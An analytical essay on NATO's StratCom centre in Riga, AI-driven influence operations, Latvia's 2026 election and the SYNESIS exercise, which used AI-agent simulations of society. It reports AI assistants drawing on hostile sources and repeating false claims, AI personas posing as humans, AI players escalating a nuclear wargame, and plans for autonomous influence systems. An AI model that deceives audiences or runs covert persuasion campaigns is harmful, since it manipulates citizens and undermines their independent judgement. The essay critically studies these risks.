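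Dependence on AI also differs from dependence on Russia. Euronews (2026) reported that when researchers asked five models about false stories from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the stories in some way and 16.6% could have served the propaganda. A person who used to get such stories from a Telegram channel might be better off asking a chatbot. The companies that build the assistants gain more from this dependence than Moscow does, because they decide which sources to trust and which arguments a model will make. Sārts's warning about Russia and China using AI to control their populations doesn't address these companies' influence.

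### The case that the fears are overstated

Sceptics' main argument is that attention is scarce, and they can make it while accepting that AI can persuade. The participants in these experiments were paid, and in the contest with expert persuaders the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this, and note that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Experiments around real elections have a similar weakness. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes one in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that promoted Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear, according to Nature Asia (2025).

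One reply is that a chatbot gives a lie more credibility than a social media post could. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. In October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked and probably AI-generated video falsely accused a Senate candidate of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims.

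This reply deals with the problem of attention, because people choose to use chatbots. But the strongest persuasion results don't apply to an assistant that repeats a bad source once, since it isn't spending a quarter of an hour arguing Russia's case with 37 claims. So far the strong effects have come from AI instructed to persuade, which has not had the large audiences of ordinary assistants. The sceptics are right about today's evidence, but their case would weaken quickly if AI with such instructions reached audiences that large.

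### Latvia's election as a test

Sārts told LETA that he expected synthetic content to spread widely "from various sides" in the elections to the Saeima, Latvia's parliament. He said his centre was setting up an AI laboratory partly to protect the vote. BB.LV reported the interview in *One of the threats in the upcoming Saeima elections*. Latvia's anti-corruption bureau and security service also expected Russian information influence, according to BB.LV's *Security services predict an increase in information influence from Russia* (2026).

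Latvians voted on 3 October 2026. The best evidence on the campaign is a study of 502 public channels on YouTube, Telegram, TikTok, Facebook and X by the Centre for East European Policy Studies, a Latvian research group. Jakone summarised it in the introduction to the interview with Sārts in *Ir*. Messages in line with the Kremlin's position more than doubled in the three months before the vote. Ordinary users posted most of them in comment sections, and channels close to the Kremlin that showed signs of inauthentic activity posted far fewer. The researchers concluded that the local audience repeated the Kremlin's messages more than the Kremlin itself spread them.

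That seems to count against the forecast, because it describes real people repeating familiar arguments. But political comments of every kind tend to multiply before an election, so a doubling means less if everyone else was also posting twice as much. And if Sārts is right that nobody can tell an AI persona from a human, some of the "ordinary users" may not have been people. That possibility doesn't confirm the forecast, though, because the apparent absence of AI personas isn't evidence that they were there, and Jakone's summary gives no figure for AI-written content.

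Journalists who investigated the campaign mostly found older methods. In *Baltic export*, written for the investigative outlet The Insider, Kanev (2026) set out to identify Russia's human agents of influence. His colleagues Mikhailova, Petrova and Obrosova (2026), in *Из России с «русофобией»* ("From Russia with 'Russophobia'"), described Telegram as the Kremlin's main channel for propaganda in Latvia since the country banned Russian state television. Some of that propaganda was presented as the work of angry Latvians, which can be done without AI.

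AI did play a part in the election through the assistants that voters could consult themselves. When the centre's researchers asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, as many as 80% of the answers drew on hostile sources. Exposure to hostile sources didn't increase as the vote approached, which suggests that it came from the assistants' normal way of searching rather than a campaign timed for the election. The study didn't show that any of these answers changed a vote.

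Two months after the election, Sārts told the podcast that Latvian society had proved resilient overall, Daily Baltic reported. He repeated his warning about AI, but the pressure he described on Latvia was at its borders, in cyberattacks and in provocations meant to frighten people.

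## How the centre uses AI for defence, and the objections

Nine days after Latvia's election, teams from 13 countries met in Riga for an exercise called SYNESIS 2026. Each team had to keep the trust of a simulated society through a series of crises. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision, played the public. By contrast, the work Sārts described to the Senate in 2017 consisted largely of studies of what Russia had already done.

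### From describing attacks to preparing for them

In 2022 the centre was still working on how to describe an attack. With its support, *Foreign information manipulation and interference defence standards* (Newman, 2022) tested DISARM, a shared catalogue that lets analysts in different countries record the same manipulation technique under the same name. *The Ethics of Outsourcing Information Conflict* (Pamment and Ahonen, 2023) discussed what governments owe the civil society groups they pay to do some of this work.

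In *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities* (January 2024), the centre's researchers Bergmanis-Korāts, Bertolin and colleagues asked which AI tools could help NATO staff understand the people they want to influence. They focused on psychological operations (PsyOps), the branch of military communication that tries to change the perceptions and behaviour of approved audiences. They recommended a model that explains behaviour by capability, opportunity and motivation. For instance, someone who checks a rumour before sharing it has to know how to check, have a reliable source within reach and care whether the rumour is true.

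The 2026 reports go further. *The NextGen Information Environment* (Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili, 2026) summarised four expert meetings from the previous year and said that thinking had already shifted to "offensive rather than defensive strategic communications", and that the open question was what form this should take. In July, *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026) argued for acting directly against the people who run influence operations. FIMI (foreign information manipulation and interference) is an EU term for manipulative behaviour by foreign actors, whether or not what they say is false.

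The centre continued its older work alongside these reports. In autumn 2025 it was still buying fake likes while setting up a laboratory to build its own AI systems.

### What the AI Laboratory is for

Sārts announced the AI Laboratory on Latvian television in October 2025. BB.LV reported that he was still hiring, in what he called a very tight labour market, and that he said the centre was already working with several leading AI laboratories in Europe and the United States. One aim was to build systems that recognise AI-generated content such as fake images. Eight months later, he said nobody could tell a synthetic person from a real one. If he was right, such systems will be hard to build. Software may still detect patterns that a reader can't, such as a hundred accounts that always post together.

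NATO StratCom COE gives the laboratory five tasks:

- designing synthetic environments and "complex digital twins" for rehearsing operations
- simulating audiences and developing AI-powered training
- protecting elections from manipulation
- building tools that predict events and support policymakers' decisions
- improving "agentic capabilities", meaning what AI agents can do in the information environment

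The election work is the easiest to defend and probably the easiest to test, because researchers can plant known fakes and count how many a system finds. A tool meant to give policymakers a "decisive edge" is much harder to test. If a minister follows its advice and the public stays calm, nobody knows what would have happened without it.

### Three days with a simulated society

The centre already had a training tool called InfoRange, which it introduced before Locked Shields, a large cyber defence exercise in April 2024. InfoRange simulates the networks that carry information, how that information spreads, and the opinions and behaviour of the people who receive it. The centre says it developed InfoRange with private companies and built it in modules so it could add new tools later. For SYNESIS, the centre planned to add AI agents to its model of how audiences behave.

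The exercise ran from 12 to 14 October. A team first received an incident. The scenarios are confidential, but Sārts gave Latvian Television a real example of the problem. He said that four hours after 19 drones arrived in Poland, a major online campaign began that tried to blame Ukraine instead of Russia. Daily Baltic's *Latvia-built AI society helps NATO train against hybrid threats* (2026) summarised the broadcast.

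The team's civilian and military members then had to agree on a response. Milenina (2026), who covered the exercise for the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal, reports that Ukraine's team included people from the foreign ministry, the cabinet secretariat, the armed forces and the state centre for countering disinformation. These offices might easily contradict each other in a real crisis, so getting them to agree within hours is itself useful practice.

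The simulated society then reacted. The team could see whether public confidence held or moved to the opposing side, and could adapt its approach to different groups. The crisis kept developing, so the team had to respond again while trying to prevent panic and keep the society functioning.

Sārts said during the exercise that some teams were performing well and others still had work to do. Ukraine's foreign ministry announced that Ukraine had won. Ukraine was not a NATO member, although Daily Baltic had described the participants as NATO teams.

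### Does a simulated society behave like a real one?

The term "digital twin" comes from engineering, where it means a software copy of a particular machine, such as a turbine. Engineers feed it readings from the real turbine and can check its predictions against what the turbine does next. A digital twin of society is a population simulated with AI to explore how the public might react to events and messages. Its predictions are much harder to check, because public attitudes such as trust in government aren't measured continuously, as a turbine's performance is.

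The centre has released little about how it built the twin. The fullest description is by Plotnikov (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper, an unfriendly source. He relayed remarks by Sārts, which he attributed to the centre's website. According to this account, people used to play the audience in such exercises, but their assumptions and prejudices could be wrong and could reinforce a team's mistakes. The centre therefore created societies of AI agents with characteristics of real societies, and the agents change their behaviour as events develop. This account fits the centre's own plan for the exercise.

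Neither that plan nor the centre's description of the laboratory specifies which language model is behind the agents, how many agents there are or what data shaped their opinions. Neither explains how the software calculates trust, and neither reports a comparison with a real population.

Jakone called the twin the first of its kind in the world when she introduced her interview with Sārts. In the United States, however, Royer's *Pineland* (2023) had already presented a wargaming platform for influence, and InfoRange had AI-driven audiences in 2024. The claim is more plausible if it means the first whole society of AI agents in a multinational exercise.

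*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes another wargame, in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. League and Dawson say in the paper's full title that they don't know what causes AI players to escalate. If designers can't explain why an AI general escalates a war, they can't assume that an AI pensioner loses faith in the government for the same reasons a human pensioner would.

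In their 2024 report, the centre's own researchers identified several ways to misjudge audiences. One is poor construct validity, meaning that a measure doesn't capture what it is supposed to. A "trust" score, for example, might track how reassuring a message sounds. Another is explaining behaviour by personality while overlooking circumstances. A simulated agent with the profile of an anxious 60-year-old may react to every alarm the same way, whereas a real woman reacts differently if the power is out or her son is in the army. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also warned that spending on AI tools could crowd out focus groups and face-to-face interviews, which are the best protection against such mistakes.

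The main reply is that training doesn't require accurate prediction. A flight simulator is useful even if its storms never happen, and officials can learn to coordinate using an imperfect simulation of the public. Human role-players are imperfect too. Sārts also reported that Ukrainian colleagues, who face hybrid attacks every day, rated the model highly. Ukraine's win is mildly encouraging, since the most experienced team should do well in a realistic simulation, but a well-prepared team might have won under almost any scoring system.

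This reply applies to practice in working together under pressure, but not to lessons about which message works, because a team that learns to please the agents may repeat the same message to real people and fail. It applies even less to the laboratory's plans for prediction and decision support. The centre could test the twin by giving it only the information available on the morning the drones reached Poland, then comparing its forecast with opinion polls taken afterwards. It would have to repeat the test for several events, including some that weren't in the underlying language model's training data.

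### The theory of defence

Sārts and his centre propose four defences: answering quickly and truthfully, disrupting the networks that spread an attack, making attacks expensive, and relying on citizens to think for themselves.

The four hours in Poland show why speed matters. Colley notes that most engagement with a post happens within a few hours, so a government that waits until the next morning is correcting a story many people have already seen. *Frontiers of Influence* (2026), a report by the Dutch think tank HCSS, lists rapid, centralised response centres and high public trust among the features of resilient countries. But speed and trust can conflict, because a government that names the wrong culprit within the hour loses the trust it was trying to protect. After a drone incursion, an honest first statement may have to leave open who sent the drones.

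Sārts accepts that a democracy can't easily offer a single "official" narrative, so he wants to target the "logistics" of disinformation, mainly bots and their networks, BB.LV reported. This avoids having to decide which opinions are acceptable. Colley finds that removing accounts can reduce the spread of material in the short term, but that operators rebuild. Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that imitated Western news sites, continued on a large scale after major takedowns. If ordinary users really did write most of the Kremlin-aligned comments before Latvia's election, disrupting bots would also have done little to reduce them.

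Sārts said SYNESIS aimed to make attacks seem expensive and ineffective to an adversary. A state can do this by making attacks fail or by punishing the attacker. Colley's evidence on punishment is mixed. After Europe banned the Russian broadcaster RT in March 2022, visits to its site from search engines fell by 100% and visits from social media by 70%, but worldwide traffic fell by only 18%. RT then set up mirror sites to get around the ban. In 2026, Russia's Social Design Agency, which is under sanctions, could still use web hosting in the Netherlands and advertising services in Ireland.

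Colley concludes that such measures do their targets real harm in the short term, but that nobody has shown they deter a well-funded state. Proof would be hard to get, because governments rarely explain why they cancel an operation. He still argues that democracies shouldn't reject disruption on principle. The risks include retaliation and resentment at home. Russia acted against Western news outlets after the bans on its own. In Taiwan, which prosecutes people who carry Chinese money into its politics, the main opposition party accuses the government of hypocrisy for ignoring American influence.

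When Sārts closed the centre's annual conference in June 2026, he said that people are the strongest form of resilience and that their "cognitive agency" is their biggest weapon, according to JBANC (2026), a Baltic American organisation that attended. Cognitive agency here means people's ability to form their own judgements. In its invitation to the conference, the centre also warned that automated systems threaten people's agency as well as deceiving them.

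Fact-checking, media literacy and "pre-bunking" (warning people about a manipulation technique before they meet it) are the least futuristic part of the theory, and Colley finds that they have the strongest research support. They also strengthen a society without targeting anyone. But media literacy and similar programmes are expensive, slow and hard to extend to a whole country, so they can't help much in the first four hours of a crisis.

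### Defence, attack and "superiority"

The centre says the laboratory's purpose is to help NATO "maintain superiority" in cognitive warfare. Sārts told LETA that the laboratory would create autonomous systems able to conduct influence operations as well as recognise them, and that it should keep Latvia ahead of Russia and level with China in AI influence. According to NATO StratCom COE, he said when he introduced InfoRange that it could train people for "defensive, and offensive operations". These offensive uses raise a fair question about whether the work is still defence.

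Part of the answer is that defenders need realistic attacks to practise against. The centre's researchers had already played the enemy in the 2019 exercise, when they lured soldiers from their posts. A detector that has never been exposed to a well-run AI campaign will probably miss the first real one. The laboratory also promises prototypes, concepts and advice, not campaigns of its own. But software that runs a convincing campaign inside a simulation could run one outside it if somebody gave it working accounts. If a government can use a twin to find which message preserves trust, an attacker could use one to find which message destroys it. Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili expect adversaries to use replicas of populations in this way.

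NATO's rules set a meaningful limit. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues explain that its PsyOps must use true information that audiences can attribute to NATO or to an ally or partner that agrees to it. A thousand AI personas posing as worried Russian mothers would break that rule even if everything they wrote was accurate. However, the rule applies to NATO's operations, and the laboratory also wants individual allies to adopt its tools. A national intelligence service that adopted a prototype would be subject to its own country's law.

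Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili propose stricter conditions for automated decisions: independent audits, outputs that outsiders can examine, and democratic oversight. They would let systems act without a human only once there is political accountability and informed public consent. These are their own recommendations, not the centre's policy. In the same report, they call for a larger NATO presence in offensive communication, with moral frameworks to justify it.

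NATO's scientists are also ambiguous about offence. *Cognitive Warfare*, a report from NATO's science and technology organisation, describes the researchers' studies as having "a purely defensive posture". But in the foreword, NATO's chief scientist calls for investment in the ability to "defend against and conduct" cognitive warfare.

Using a simulation to test which message keeps citizens' trust also creates a tension at home, because it treats them as an audience to manage, while cognitive agency means that they judge for themselves what their government tells them. The two are compatible if officials use the simulation to find out where an honest explanation is unclear, but they conflict if officials use it to choose whichever version of events people receive best. A trust score alone doesn't show how officials used the simulation, so the centre's defensive role depends on who can see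 what a team tested and why.

### Is it warfare?

Sārts talks about "cognitive wars", and his centre places the laboratory in "the cognitive warfare domain". In *Cognitive warfare*, an article in a Cambridge University Press journal, Zilincik (2026) argues that this language misdescribes the problem. He says that war requires both sides to use violence or be ready to, and that online propaganda doesn't meet that test. He would call it attempted subversion, an effort to create or deepen conflict within a society.

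He also objects to the claim by NATO's transformation command that the brain is "both the target and the weapon". The Three Swords (2025), the magazine of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, repeated the claim. An attacker may spread a video on Telegram, hoping to frighten people. The video is the means, Telegram is the place and fear is the intended effect. Someone who treats the mind as all three can easily forget that the video may frighten nobody.

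Zilincik's other main criticism is that writers on cognitive warfare say too little about emotion, although emotions move people to act. He recommends that governments identify which emotion an attack exploits. The Lisa story in Germany worked through anger, while drones over a border are more likely to cause fear. Telling people where to find shelter might ease their fear of drones, but it would not have calmed the protesters in Germany. Treating every hostile post as an act of war, by contrast, encourages governments to respond to all of them, including the many that achieve nothing.

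Defenders of the term accept some of this. *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025), first published in Small Wars Journal, concedes that there is no common understanding of it, but proposes a narrower definition based on targeted messages and nonviolent methods. *Emotionally based strategic communications as a new tool in defensive cognitive warfare* (2026) keeps the label and focuses on emotion. NATO's scientists say that cognition isn't a separate domain like land or sea. Zilincik also disputes the argument that NATO needs the concept because its adversaries use it. He says that copying an opponent's idea doesn't make it a good one, and that Russia's broad notion of war served it badly when it invaded Ukraine.

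His criticism applies more to the slogans than to the centre's more technical work. The 2024 report already included motivation in its model of behaviour and warned that a single positive-to-negative score can't capture something as complex as emotion. SYNESIS would be more informative if it showed teams whether the simulated public was afraid, angry or proud, as well as whether it trusted them.

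Sārts's own account of the history also supports Zilincik's term, "subversion". If Russia is using KGB methods from the 1970s with better technology, the term describes them well, as it has for decades. The word "warfare" is useful for getting the attention of defence ministries, which fund laboratories. But it also makes it easier to treat a citizen who repeats a Kremlin argument as part of an enemy force, which is a poor way to defend independent judgement.

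### How much of the shift is Sārts's doing

Sārts raised the underlying idea early, telling the Senate about attacks on "human consciousness" in 2017, three years before NATO's transformation command began exploring cognitive warfare. He drafts the centre's annual programme and has been the public face of InfoRange, the laboratory and SYNESIS.

The vocabulary comes more from NATO. Its 2021 Warfighting Capstone Concept included "cognitive superiority" among the alliance's long-term aims, four years before the centre used similar language for its laboratory. In 2022 NATO's science board made cognitive warfare a strategic research challenge, and the resulting work has involved more than 200 experts from 26 allied and partner countries. A director of the centre who wanted support for an AI project therefore had good reason to describe it in those terms.

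The boldest arguments for offence come from the people who wrote the reports. Sārts was one of 43 named participants in the meetings behind *The NextGen Information Environment*. The organisers did not assign papers or attribute comments to individuals. Member countries also had to approve the centre's programme, and Latvia supplied much of the money.

The centre's move towards simulation is easier to connect with Sārts. He was promoting training against AI-driven audiences by early 2024, and in 2025 he told LETA that teams from different countries would practise in an AI-made environment the following year, which they did. The available documents don't name the person who first proposed the idea.
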